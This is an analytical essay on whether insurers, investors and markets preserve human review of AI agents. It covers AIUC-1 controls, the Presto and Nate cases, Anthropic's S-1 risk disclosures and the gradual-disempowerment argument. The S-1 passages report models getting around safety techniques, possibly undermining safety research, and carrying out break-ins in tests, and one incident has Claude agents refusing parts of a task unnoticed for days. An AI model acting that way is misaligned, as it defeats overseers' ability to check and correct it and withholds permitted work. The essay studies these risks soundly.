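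*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers price the risk of each task separately. They would estimate the expected loss from the record of what an agent did for a particular customer, and a person would review the work only when that loss justified the cost. This is close to the threshold for reviewing risky refunds, except that the insurer, rather than the shop, estimates the loss. The paper is a research proposal and doesn't show what any insurer charges.

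Insurers do give discounts for safety measures in other fields, as Trout and colleagues document.

| Type of insurance | What earned the lower premium | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Strong security, such as login codes and reliable backups | Up to 25% |
| Medical malpractice by anaesthetists | Following safety practices drawn from past claims | 15–25% |
| Nuclear power plants | Good results in engineers' safety inspections | Up to about 40% |

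These figures show that insurers give discounts for safety they can observe. They don't measure the value of having a human approve an AI agent's actions, and a similar discount for human approval would often not cover the reviewers' wages. Alder, the invented invoice company, spends $2 million a year on 20 reviewers. A 25% discount would cover that cost only if Alder's annual premium would otherwise be at least $8 million, or 16% of its revenue.

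Insurers can influence a business more by refusing cover than by offering a discount, because many businesses need insurance before customers or lenders will deal with them. If Alder would lose a quarter of its customers without a policy, and an insurer required human approval of large payments, Alder would probably keep its reviewers even without a discount. Such a requirement would be strong evidence that insurers see human review as a risk control. In the sources so far, the conditions for AI cover include technical tests and acceptable risk management, but not a person's approval of each action.

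### AIUC-1 and the supplemental clerk

AIUC has put more of its expectations in writing than most insurers. It publishes AIUC-1, a standard for companies that build or use AI agents, and revises it every quarter. To earn a certificate, a company must pass an audit and its agent must reach set scores in tests. AIUC-1 requires these tests every quarter. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and frameworks and find that only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on test scores.

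In July 2026, AIUC sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* includes an example that closely resembles the mistaken refund, in which an agent attempts a refund it is not authorised to make or uses the wrong payment tool. AIUC lists the controls from its standard that would address this risk.

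| Control in AIUC-1 | What it does | Effect on the $1,800 refund |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Restricts the agent to approved tools and checks how it uses them | Might block it, if the check compares the amount with the order |
| D003.2 | Limits the number or size of transactions | Blocks it if the limit is $500 |
| D003.3 | Records each use of a tool | Helps the shop find the error later |
| D003.4 | Requires a person to approve sensitive actions | Blocks it if the clerk notices the amount |
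| D004.1 | Has an independent tester try to provoke unauthorised actions | May reveal the weakness before a customer does |

D003.4 is the only control that AIUC describes as applying "where selected as a supplemental control". In its example, a company can therefore meet the objective without a clerk by using restricted tools, spending limits, records and outside tests. This is reasonable for the $1,800 refund, because a spending limit isn't affected by fatigue and costs almost nothing per transaction. But the limit would not stop a mistaken $400 refund, and neither would a list of approved tools if the agent used an approved one. Whether those smaller errors justify employing a clerk depends on how many there are.

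AIUC's general advice gives people a larger role. For actions with serious financial, legal or customer consequences, it says that suitable controls may include prior human approval, approval by two people, limits, automatic monitoring and passing difficult cases to staff. The company chooses among these according to the risk. AIUC treats it as a basic requirement that staff can pause the agent or take away its permissions, and says that somebody should test that this works.

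Another control, C007, concerns flagging risky outputs for a person to review. If the agent acts before anyone reads the flag, the review cannot stop the first bad payment. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a certificate is evidence of such review only if C007 was mandatory in the version used. An investor would need to ask which version that was and which controls the company selected.

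AIUC both writes the standard and sells the insurance, which could make the standard better. An ordinary certifier loses little if an agent it certified later causes a disaster, while an insurer has to pay for it. AIUC therefore has a financial reason to require controls that prevent losses, at least to the extent that it bears those losses itself instead of passing them to partner insurers. But it also earns more when more companies seek certification, which gives it a reason to avoid requirements that customers find expensive. Human approval is one of the most expensive controls on the list. AIUC may have made it supplemental because it thinks other controls work better, because it wants to keep the standard attractive to customers, or both.

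Trout and colleagues disclose that three of them work for AIUC and say that other co-authors reviewed the fairness of the comparison between standards. Comparing AIUC-1 with other standards is easier than testing whether certified companies suffer fewer losses, and those companies have no published claims record yet. Until they do, the standard is evidence of what one insurer considers good practice, but not of what reduces claims.

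AIUC could make human approval easier to price by testing the reviewers as well as the agent. A tester could plant fake errors in a reviewer's queue, as airport security does with fake threats, and report to the insurer how many the reviewer caught. AIUC already asks for records of human approvals and overrides, but those records alone don't show which approvals were mistakes.

### What cyber insurance suggests

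Cyber insurance went through a similar period of unclear wording and scarce data. It has existed in substantive form for only about 20 years, according to an expert quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. Insurers at first relied on yearly questionnaires, which customers often answered incorrectly, sometimes on purpose. Insurers later settled on requiring minimum controls such as multi-factor authentication, where users need a code or device as well as a password.

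Competition among insurers delayed those requirements, because when premiums are low, an insurer that insists on better security risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues think earlier minimum requirements might have made the 2020 and 2021 surge in ransomware, in which criminals locked companies' data and demanded payment, less severe. Premiums rose abruptly after the surge. An insurer that required human approval of AI agents' payments today could face the same problem, because a competitor could cover the same company without requiring it to hire people to approve them.

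Trout and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence on whether the required controls reduced losses. One is the difference in loss ratios among the 20 largest US cyber insurers. The loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer pays out for claims and legal defence. The gap between the best and worst quarter of these insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 points in 2020, during the ransomware surge. Trout and colleagues argue that the best insurers chose their customers more carefully and helped them prevent attacks.

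This evidence is weaker than it looks, because grouping insurers by their results guarantees a gap between the best and the worst. If all 20 insurers were equally good, and luck alone gave their loss ratios a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, the best five would still beat the worst five by about 53 points on average. A year with more volatile losses would widen the gap without any change in skill. The figures would be more convincing if the same insurers did best year after year. The report mentions that Beazley and Corvus, which help customers with security, have low loss ratios, but it gives no such comparison for all 20.

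The other evidence comes from a survey of German businesses. Losses from cyberattacks rose by about 70% over four years at insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. Insurers' requirements may have led companies to improve their security. But the difference could also have arisen without those requirements making any company safer, if insurers turned away the companies with the worst security or if careful companies were more likely to buy a policy.

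Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurance has improved security. One reason is that insurance can encourage criminals, who may expect a larger payment from an insured company. This problem applies to AI agents only when someone attacks them, not when they make mistakes such as entering the wrong amount.

An underwriter can use software to check many of a company's security settings from outside in minutes, but cannot see how closely a clerk is paying attention. A clerk's attention also varies through the day, while a login code works the same way every time. Cyber insurance is therefore a better precedent for requiring spending limits on agents than for requiring clerks to approve their actions. AI developers could help by sharing records of what customers' agents do. These records can show whether an agent paused for approval when it was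 supposed to, but not whether the person who approved the action had read it.

### Missing data and larger limits

Underwriters would need claims data to know what human approval is worth, and they have very little. Trout and colleagues note that public incident databases rarely, if ever, give a cost in dollars. Some agents also produce plausible but wrong results while appearing to work normally, so the losses may go unreported. One in five insurance professionals surveyed by the broker Gallagher said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI, according to Rosanes. That result doesn't show how large the losses were or whether anyone had checked the AI's work.

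Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool their records of incidents and near misses. Their proposed list of basic facts covers the kind of system, the harm, the estimated loss and the causes, but has no separate entry for whether a person approved the action. Adding one would let insurers compare similar losses with and without approval. AIUC comes closer in its comments to the Financial Stability Board, suggesting that incidents be classified by the source of the failure, with human oversight as one category, and that records show which control limited the loss.

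Malpractice insurance for anaesthetists shows how pooled claims data can improve safety. After premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and doctors began analysing confidential claims together and used the results to develop safer practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients to 1 in 100,000 by the 1990s. Many experts regard the project as a major cause, though medical technology was also improving. AI agents change far faster than anaesthetists' work does, so a similar project for agents would have to produce results within months to be useful.

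Insurers are reluctant to share data because private knowledge of losses lets them set better prices than their competitors. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers would earn more from a larger market, and that by working together they could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030. The report also includes AIUC's estimate that a well-developed insurance market could add about $200 billion to US economic output over ten years. AIUC got this figure by raising and lowering the US score on an International Monetary Fund index of AI readiness. Because AIUC chose the size of those changes itself, the estimate illustrates how much insurance might matter but is not evidence that insurance would have that effect.

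Insurers could offer larger discounts for human approval if policies had higher limits. The refund shop faced a 1-in-500 yearly chance of a $400 million disaster, and full review would halve that chance. A policy with today's highest limit of $50 million would cost $100,000 a year at a fair price. A well-informed insurer could therefore cut the premium by $50,000 if clerks reviewed every refund. Review is worth another $50,000 to the owners, who would still lose their company in the disaster. The total of $100,000 is about a quarter of the $399,000 that full review costs the shop on routine refunds. The limit would have to reach about $349 million for the premium cut and the owners' $50,000 to cover that cost, and the owners would be unlikely to buy that much cover unless a law or a large customer required it.

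## What do companies tell investors about human oversight, and who asks?

Shareholders mostly have to rely on what a company publishes about its human reviewers, whereas an insurer can refuse cover until the company answers questions about them. US authorities have accused the restaurant technology company Presto Automation, and the founder of the shopping app Nate, of telling investors that AI was doing work that people in other countries actually did.

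### Presto's hidden order takers

Presto sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that takes drive-through orders. The company's shares began trading in September 2022 after it merged with a listed shell company. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto claimed in five official filings that the system eliminated "human order taking". This was false, according to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the order that settled the case brought against the company by the SEC, the US market regulator.

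The first version of Presto's own technology turned the customer's speech into text. A worker, usually in the Philippines or India, had to read the text and enter every order, which the system then confirmed aloud to the customer. In June 2023, Presto began testing a better version at a few restaurants, where workers still entered about 70% of orders.

Presto also told investors that its "automated order completion" rate was 95–99% at its largest customer. That customer's restaurants used technology from another company, Hi Auto, and Presto did not adequately disclose this. The rate's definition was also misleading, because Presto counted an order as automated if the restaurant's own staff had not stepped in, even if someone on another continent had typed it.

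| What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| "Automated order completion" at the largest customer, as Presto reported it in 2022 and January 2023 | 95–99% |
| Orders completed without restaurant staff, average for Presto's own technology, reported in December 2023 | 85% |
| Orders completed without any person, newest version, second half of 2023 | About 30% |
| Orders completed without any person, original version | 0% |

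Upstart's automation rate also leaves out some human work, but Upstart's investors, unlike Presto's, can allow for it because the company publishes its definition. Presto's executives knew the wording was a problem. In October 2022, one told colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising the system. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was telling investors its AI was more than 95% accurate when people were processing every order.

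While making these and other misleading statements, Presto's side of the merger raised about $55.5 million from investors in September 2022, and Presto raised another $9.5 million in May 2023. Presto began to correct the statements only after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023, it disclosed that off-site workers entered and corrected orders. In November, it said that more than 70% of orders needed the workers' help. In December, it said that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that workers handled every order at most of the others.

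Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered the company not to break the rules again but imposed no fine, after considering Presto's poor financial condition. Nasdaq had stopped trading in Presto's shares in August 2024. Mira (2025), in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*, reports that a group led by the venture capital firm Remus Capital bought Presto's assets in December 2024 and invested $18 million. The business kept its staff and customers and became a private company called Presto Phoenix.

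### Nate's "effectively zero" automation rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in about 2018 and raised more than $40 million from investors. Its app promised to buy an item from any online shop with a single tap, using AI to choose the size, fill in the address and pay. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, Saniger told investors that the app worked "without human intervention" except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

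Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a briefing from the law firm that investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, adds that Saniger claimed a success rate of 93–97%. He also allegedly prioritized investors' orders so that the app would seem to work smoothly, which would have misled anyone who tried it before buying shares. Prosecutors say he restricted employees' access to the screen that displayed the automation rate and told them the figure was a trade secret.

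Nate collapsed in 2023. In April 2025, prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that he denied the charges and that the court released him on a $250,000 bond, which lets him live in Spain. The court scheduled a status conference for 5 November 2026, and the SEC is suing him separately. Quinn Emanuel describes this as the first case about AI disclosure to head for trial instead of a settlement. The allegations remain unproven.

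### Were investors paying for the absence of people?

An invented example shows why Presto's investors would care about the order takers. Suppose a restaurant pays $2,500 a month for a system that takes 9,000 orders, and each order an off-site worker enters costs 20 cents.

| Orders a worker enters | Monthly cost of workers | Share of the fee left, before computing and other costs |
|---|---|---|
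| 100% | $1,800 | 28% |
| 70% | $1,260 | 50% |
| 5% | $90 | 96% |

Investors pay very different multiples for a company that looks like a call centre, with people involved in 100% of cases, and one that looks like a software business, with people involved in 5%. The SEC also cites an analyst who covered Presto and took its rates to mean that no person had been involved. The analyst would have considered the truth important when rating the shares.

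This is good evidence that investors valued automation, but it doesn't show how much they valued it. The $65 million bought shares in a whole company, including its contracts with restaurants and its older business in table-top tablets. Presto had also misled investors about who owned the technology, and they might have cared more about that. The share-price reaction to the November 2023 disclosure wouldn't show the value of automation either, because Presto made the disclosure in a prospectus supplement, a document companies use when selling securities, and investors often mark shares down when a company sells more of them.

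The hidden workers also did a different job from the clerk who approves refunds. At Nate, they allegedly made the purchases themselves. At Presto, they entered the orders, although they also corrected what the software had misheard. One executive wrote in January 2022 that accuracy was "not a major concern" with people involved. Both companies are therefore evidence mainly of how investors view human labour, and only partly of how they view human oversight.

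After a June 2022 news article questioned Nate's use of AI, Saniger allegedly told investors that the company used people only to handle payment risks, prepare training data, train the model and finish unusual purchases. If he was trying to reassure them, he presumably expected them to accept some human oversight, such as checks on risky payments, more readily than people doing the routine work.

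Quinn Emanuel also summarises cases against two investment advisers and an advertising company. In each, the authorities said the company had exaggerated its technology. None involved invented human reviewers. People usually lie in the direction that raises the price, so this pattern fits the view that investors see workers as a cost. But the pattern may also arise because an invented reviewer is harder to discover than a hidden call centre with hundreds of employees, and because regulators have been looking specifically for exaggerated claims about AI. The law that Presto broke covers any untrue statement that matters to investors, so it would also apply to a lender that falsely claimed to have a person approve every loan, if investors cared whether one did.

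### Anthropic's 93 pages of risks

Anthropic's disclosures cover more than board oversight. On 26 October 2026, the company published its S-1, the document a US company must file before first selling shares to the public. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages.

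*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section of the company's IPO filing has 69,800 words and would take almost five hours to read. Its length is weak evidence of candour, because the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words on its risks. But some of the warnings are unusual, and several concern operating checks.

Anthropic warns that AI systems are increasingly able to take consequential actions "with less human oversight" and could cause harm at scale before anyone intervenes. Mills reports a more specific warning, that agents could work faster than human reviewers can monitor. Suppose the amount of work a company's agents do doubles each year while its team of reviewers grows by 20%. If the reviewers check half of the work now, they will check 30% next year and 18% the year after.

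Anthropic's own staff face the same problem. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a passage about Claude's growing role in writing the company's code and doing its research, including safety research. Anthropic says that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models. If Claude helps test its own safety, a fault in the model can weaken the test meant to find it. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

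Anthropic describes its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour as "incomplete" and says people or models have got around them before and may do so again (ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026)). It also discloses the break-ins its models carried out during tests. Nolan also quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The $50 million limit on the largest standalone AI policies is consistent with that warning.

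Anthropic tells investors that a serious incident at any leading AI developer could bring public backlash and strict new rules for all of them. Suppose five developers, including Anthropic, each have an independent 2% chance of such an incident every year. The chance of at least one incident in a year is 9.6%. If Anthropic made its own systems perfectly safe, that chance would fall only to 7.8%. Its shareholders would pay for all of its extra checks, but those checks would remove less than a fifth of the risk, which gives shareholders a reason to want rules that bind its competitors as well.

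These warnings give investors good reason to think that oversight may weaken. To price oversight, investors would also need to know how much of the agents' work people check, how many errors those people catch and how quickly they act. Anthropic has published one small fact of this kind in a separate report on its alignment research. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Claude agents refused to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. The refusals seem to have done little harm, but a three-day delay could be far more serious in other cases, since Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Investors can't work out from one incident how long such behaviour usually goes unnoticed, but they could from a yearly average.

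Mills calls Anthropic's filing unusually candid, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal business. Both can be right, since a company can describe alarming risks at length without saying how much profit it would give up to reduce them. If Mowshowitz is right, the company's managers seem to believe that spending heavily on safety would put investors off. But Anthropic also tells investors that leading AI companies must invest in safety, and it uses its reputation for safety to win business customers.

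According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to develop better AI faster, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Investors are therefore buying into a business that needs its agents to do more of the work and warns that people may not be able to keep up with them. Mills also points to commercial pressure and notes that Anthropic admits its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

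A prospectus also covers only harm that reaches shareholders. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that AI needs a second kind of prospectus, because the existing kind contains little about the risks to everyone else. The refund shop, for example, would have little reason to discuss at length in its prospectus the $350 million in losses that a disaster could impose on other people.

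### Passing the checking to customers

Companies also address oversight in their contracts. Anthropic tells businesses that build on its models not to rely on any output or action "without independently confirming" its accuracy, according to the terms reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Terms*. Anthropic also says that actions may contain errors or may not work as the customer intended.

Taken literally, this clause would require a refund shop that uses Claude to have people check all one million of its refunds, which would cost $1.2 million a year in wages. The shop probably wouldn't do that, because full review loses money on routine refunds. But the clause would make it harder for the shop to blame Anthropic when the agent sends $1,800 instead of $180. Investors should therefore assume that the shop will bear most of the cost of its agent's mistakes, and ask what it does to catch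 them.

### Who asks?

The questions on record from professional investors who studied Presto were mostly about technology and sales. In December 2022, an asset manager told the company to be "front and center" about having only one commercial customer for Presto Voice, very little revenue from it and no patents. In August 2023, employees of an investment bank asked whether Hi Auto supplied the underlying AI and what would happen if it stopped. The SEC does not mention either of them asking how many orders humans entered. It chose these examples to show that Presto's omissions mattered, so they are not a complete list of what investors asked.

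The analyst who misunderstood the automation rates learned the truth from the November 2023 disclosure, almost two years after Presto began publishing those rates. Presto gave up more information in the regulator's investigation than it had in response to investors' questions. No employee at the company was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings.

Nate's investors asked about automation during due diligence, and Saniger allegedly lied to them. Watching the app make a purchase would not have shown whether it was automated if contractors were ready to complete the order by hand. Investors would have needed evidence that he could not easily stage, such as records of the company's payments to its call centre or the dashboard he was hiding.

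When analysts discuss governance, they often mean who controls the company. In a scorecard written before Anthropic's S-1, PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and expected the filing to move it to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of any item. The open questions included whether a special class of shares would give Dario and Daniela Amodei control, and whether the trust that helps choose the company's directors would keep its role. The answers matter for safety in the long run, since whoever controls Anthropic can decide to slow down, but investors can't learn from them how many people review the code that Claude writes.

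The investors covered by Sodali and Glass Lewis also asked mainly about boards and policies. A fund with shares in thousands of companies has some reason to ask about boards even if it cares more about clerks, because it can compare board committees from public documents but can't easily compare clerks.

An investor can read every warning about human review and still not know which companies are careful. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research told Ortutay that US listing rules make companies set out their risks very clearly, so that people understand what they are buying. That is true of many other risks.

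### Why vague disclosure prevents a price

Of the two invented invoice companies, Alder has 20 reviewers and Birch has 100. Suppose Alder's $12 million and Birch's $3 million of yearly losses from errors are now averages over many years, made up mostly of rare failures that have not happened yet, so they do not appear in either company's accounts. Both companies tell investors only that they "maintain appropriate human oversight".

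Investors can see each company's gross profit and know that the two companies' expected losses average $7.5 million. They value each company at 10 times the gross profit they think will be left after losses.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $35.5 million | $27.5 million |
| True expected loss from errors | $12 million | $3 million |
| Value if investors knew the true loss | $235 million | $245 million |
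| Value if investors assume the average loss | $280 million | $200 million |

Investors can see the wages of Birch's reviewers, so they count that cost in full, but they assume that Birch makes as many expensive mistakes as Alder. As a result, Birch sells for $80 million less than Alder, even though it is the better company. If the wages were hidden too, investors would pay $240 million for each company, and Birch would still get no credit for its extra care.

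Birch's managers can then raise its market value from $200 million to $280 million by dismissing 80 reviewers, although this lowers its true expected profit by $1 million a year. Once investors realise that both companies are careless, they will value each at $235 million. By then the reviewers will be gone, and the managers may have sold their shares.

Lenders face the same difficulty. Suppose a careless borrower has a 1% chance each year of being bankrupted by an agent error, a careful one has a 0.5% chance, and the lender would lose 60% of its money in either case. On a $100 million loan, the lender must charge the careless company $600,000 a year to cover this risk and the careful one $300,000. If it lends to equal numbers of each and can't tell them apart, it will charge both $450,000. A credit-rating agency, which can see some information that borrowers don't publish, could help by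 examining the reviewers' records. But even a perfectly informed lender would charge the careful company only $300,000 a year less than the careless one, enough to pay three of Birch's reviewers.

In theory, careful companies can solve this problem themselves. If Birch proved that its expected loss is only $3 million, its value would rise by $45 million. Investors would then take Alder's silence as a bad sign and cut its value to $235 million. With many companies, this would lead to what economists call unravelling. The best would disclose first, then the next best would disclose to separate themselves from those still silent, until only the worst had nothing to gain by disclosing.

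It stops early if disclosure is expensive. Suppose many companies differ only in their expected losses, which are spread evenly between zero and $12 million a year, and investors value each dollar of yearly loss at 10 dollars. Disclosure costs a company K million dollars, including the expected cost of lawsuits. Those with a loss below t will disclose, where:

t = 12 − K/5

The formula comes from a company with a loss of exactly t. If it doesn't disclose, investors assume it has the average loss of the silent companies, (t + 12)/2. Disclosure therefore raises its value by 10 × (12 − t)/2, and the company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent when this gain equals K. If disclosure costs $20 million, t is $8 million, so two-thirds of the companies disclose. At $60 million or more, none do, and investors learn nothing about any of them.

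The calculation also assumes that investors believe the figures. A company could publish a high detection rate after testing its clerks on easy errors, or count a mistake as caught when the clerk noticed it but did nothing. Presto's 95% figure was precise, but it was misleading to investors until they knew what it measured.

### Lawsuits and attackers

Companies can reasonably reply that publishing details may invite lawsuits. If the refund shop announces that its clerks catch 60% of errors, and that rate later falls to 40% because a better agent has made errors rarer, shareholders may sue over the old figure. A claim like "We maintain appropriate human oversight" is much harder to prove false. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take particular care with concrete, verifiable figures. It also cites a count of US shareholder class actions over AI, which rose from seven in 2023 to 15 in 2024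 and 16 in 2025.

Sixteen is small next to the thousands of companies listed in the US. Vague wording did not protect Presto. Its executives had discussed in messages how misleading their terms were, and the SEC used those messages against the company. The rule Presto broke covers carelessness as well as intentional deception. A company that defines its rates clearly and has somebody check them before publication may be safer than one that uses impressive phrases without explaining them.

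Preventing fraud is a better reason for keeping some facts private. If the shop reveals that clerks check only refunds above $500, a criminal can submit 100 false claims for $499 each and collect $49,900 without a clerk reviewing any of them. Banks and insurers whose agents make payments have the same problem. A company can reasonably refuse to publish its thresholds, the hours when fewest people are on duty, or the types of fraud that its software doesn't detect.

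Investors could set a price without those details, using the yearly loss from agents' errors, the share of actions that people check, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. An outside auditor could plant 100 errors in the shop's queue without telling the clerks. If the clerks caught 60, the true detection rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 50% and 70%. If they caught 600 of 1,000, the range would narrow to about 57–63%. A criminal would learn from these figures that some false claims get through, but not which ones.

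Companies can also use confidentiality as an excuse, as Saniger allegedly did with his "trade secret" claim. A company that will not publish its review rules can still show them in confidence to an auditor, an insurer or a large lender, and publish the auditor's conclusion. Nate's investors would have learned more from one outsider with access to the automation dashboard than from demonstrations.

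## Does market pressure remove human checks or preserve them?

Birch's managers could add $80 million to its market value by dismissing 80 reviewers, because investors can see the reviewers' wages but not the errors they prevent. Whether managers at real companies make such cuts depends on how they are paid, what they have promised investors, what their competitors charge, and who pays for mistakes.

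### From the share price to the reviewer's desk

Share-based pay gives managers a personal stake in that $80 million. If Birch's chief executive owns 2% of the company and can sell at once, the dismissals are worth $1.6 million to them. If they must hold the shares until investors know both companies' true losses, the dismissals cost them $200,000, because Birch will be worth $235 million instead of $245 million. This reasoning is standard in economics, but nobody appears to have tested it by comparing review teams at companies with different pay schemes.

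There is better evidence that managers promise investors savings from automation. Lemonade's finance chief told analysts that lower claims-handling costs should keep helping gross profit. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, estimated that its AI customer-service assistant would improve its 2024 profit by $40 million. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* describes the automation as part of a push to cut costs before Klarna went public. If investors valued Klarna at 20 times yearly profit, that $40 million would be worth $800 million, or about 5% of the $15 billion valuation Klarna was seeking, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Managers who have given investors a figure like that will find it harder to hire people back.

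Competitors' prices add to the pressure only if careless companies can avoid paying for their errors. The table compares the two invoice companies' yearly costs, using the losses of $12 million and $3 million given earlier.

| Yearly cost | Alder (20 reviewers) | Birch (100 reviewers) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and reviewers | $14.5 million | $22.5 million |
| Total if the company pays for all its errors | $26.5 million | $25.5 million |
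| Total if it pays for a quarter of them | $17.5 million | $23.25 million |

If each company pays for all its errors, Birch has lower costs and can undercut Alder, so competition protects Birch's reviewers. If customers and other people bear three-quarters of the losses, Alder can charge 11% less than Birch and still earn slightly more. If large errors are rare, Alder can also charge less for several years before its first large loss. These figures are invented, and there is little real evidence. Lemonade's chief executive has said that the company may use its savings to cut prices, but that doesn't show that a competitor dismissed its own reviewers in response.

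A company can also keep its reviewers and give each of them more to check. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor with an AI assistant. The doctor could spend the saved time listening to patients, or the practice's managers could dismiss four other doctors and give this one five times as many patients. The essay argues that market incentives determine which happens. One survey suggests that some companies do cut too many staff. Of 2,000 hiring managers, 38% said they had underestimated the need for human quality control, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026). The survey doesn't show whether the remaining staff had less time for each case.

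Once reviewers have too little time, approval can become a formality. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that companies which do not reward vigilance may "quietly lose it", and that requiring a human in the loop without changing pay creates an illusion of control. The warning comes from economic theory, but the behaviour it predicts is well documented. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Nobody has measured how often investor pressure to cut costs causes this inside companies.

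### Removing, thinning or replacing a check

Replacing human review with an automated limit may let fewer errors through. Suppose the refund shop's clerks review the riskiest 100,000 refunds, which contain 7,000 errors worth $150 each. The shop could keep the clerks, give them a third of the time per refund, dismiss them, or replace them with software that compares every amount with the original order. We assume that clerks catch 60% of errors at their current pace and 20% when hurried. The software catches 70%, costs $30,000 a year and blocks 3% of correct refunds.

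| | Does a person approve each refund? | Cost of checking, including wrong rejections | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the clerks | Yes | $129,300 | $420,000 | $549,300 |
| Give them a third of the time | Yes | $49,300 | $840,000 | $889,300 |
| Dismiss them | No | $0 | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Replace them with software | No | $57,900 | $315,000 | $372,900 |

Hurrying the clerks saves $80,000 in wages but adds $420,000 in errors. The shop can still truthfully tell investors that a person approves every risky refund. If it installs the software, it can no longer say that, even though it would make the fewest expensive mistakes. An investor who only asks whether a human is in the loop would prefer hurrying the clerks to installing the software.

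Software can be the better check, as it was in Anthropic's test. But the shop's software only compares amounts, so it would approve a refund to a thief who asked for the right sum. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know what to check. The shop could let software check the amounts and keep a clerk to review suspected fraud.

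A falling number of reviewers is poor evidence that market pressure has weakened a company's controls. We would need to know what replaced the reviewers and whether the company tested the replacement before they left.

### The argument that competition erodes human control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest case that competition will remove people. It argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human work. If AI does that work more cheaply, companies and governments lose a reason to serve people, and those that resist the change are outcompeted by those that don't. This could happen without any AI system trying to seize power.

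"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that firms which keep strict human oversight will be at "a significant competitive disadvantage" because AI can make decisions faster than people can check them. Companies can also copy an AI system for the cost of computing, while a human expert needs years of training, so investors have a reason to fund businesses that grow without hiring. Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but face few equivalent costs for AI.

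Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. This could weaken oversight even at a company that wants to keep it. The accounting firm that replaced most of its junior staff with agents still had senior reviewers, but in ten years it may struggle to find new ones, because few people will have learned the work by preparing accounts themselves.

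Companies that profit from automation could then use their money to influence the rules meant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore doubt that people will simply notice the problem and stop it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

These are predictions about more capable AI, and the evidence from investors so far only partly supports them. Investors pay higher multiples for companies that can grow without hiring. But the average share-price reaction to AI-related layoffs was close to zero, which is hard to reconcile with a strong general preference for removing people. The comparison of Alder and Birch shows that oversight is a disadvantage only when it costs a company more than the errors it prevents would have.

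Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, forming coalitions and resisting. Jedlička borrows the historian Roland's metaphor that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. But Jedlička doesn't show that resistance will succeed, and some of the paper's historical examples, such as the growth of the arms industry, involve technologies that governments and businesses kept building.

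*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that people may stop doing most of the work and making most of the decisions. It argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income will go to people who own capital, so the likely result is extreme inequality of power among humans rather than everyone losing power. It describes a hypothetical owner who competes successfully by letting AI make money "with 0 oversight". This argument responds to the claim that all humans will lose control, but it gives no reason to think that companies will keep their reviewers.

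The same essay argues that handing decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. The author expects that a gradual problem would leave time to respond, and that a few governments and large AI companies could coordinate. The author guesses that disempowerment of everyone, if AI reliably does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't do what people intend.

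But a company needs to know that its AI is reliable before it can safely stop checking, and finding out takes time. A lender that tests its agent for six months will launch later than a competitor that decides its agent looks good enough. Even if both agents are equally safe, the competitor gains customers by skipping the test. If the competitor's agent is dangerous, nobody will have found out before it launches. Competition can therefore discourage companies from gathering the evidence people would need to decide when human checks are no longer necessary.

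### Companies that brought people back
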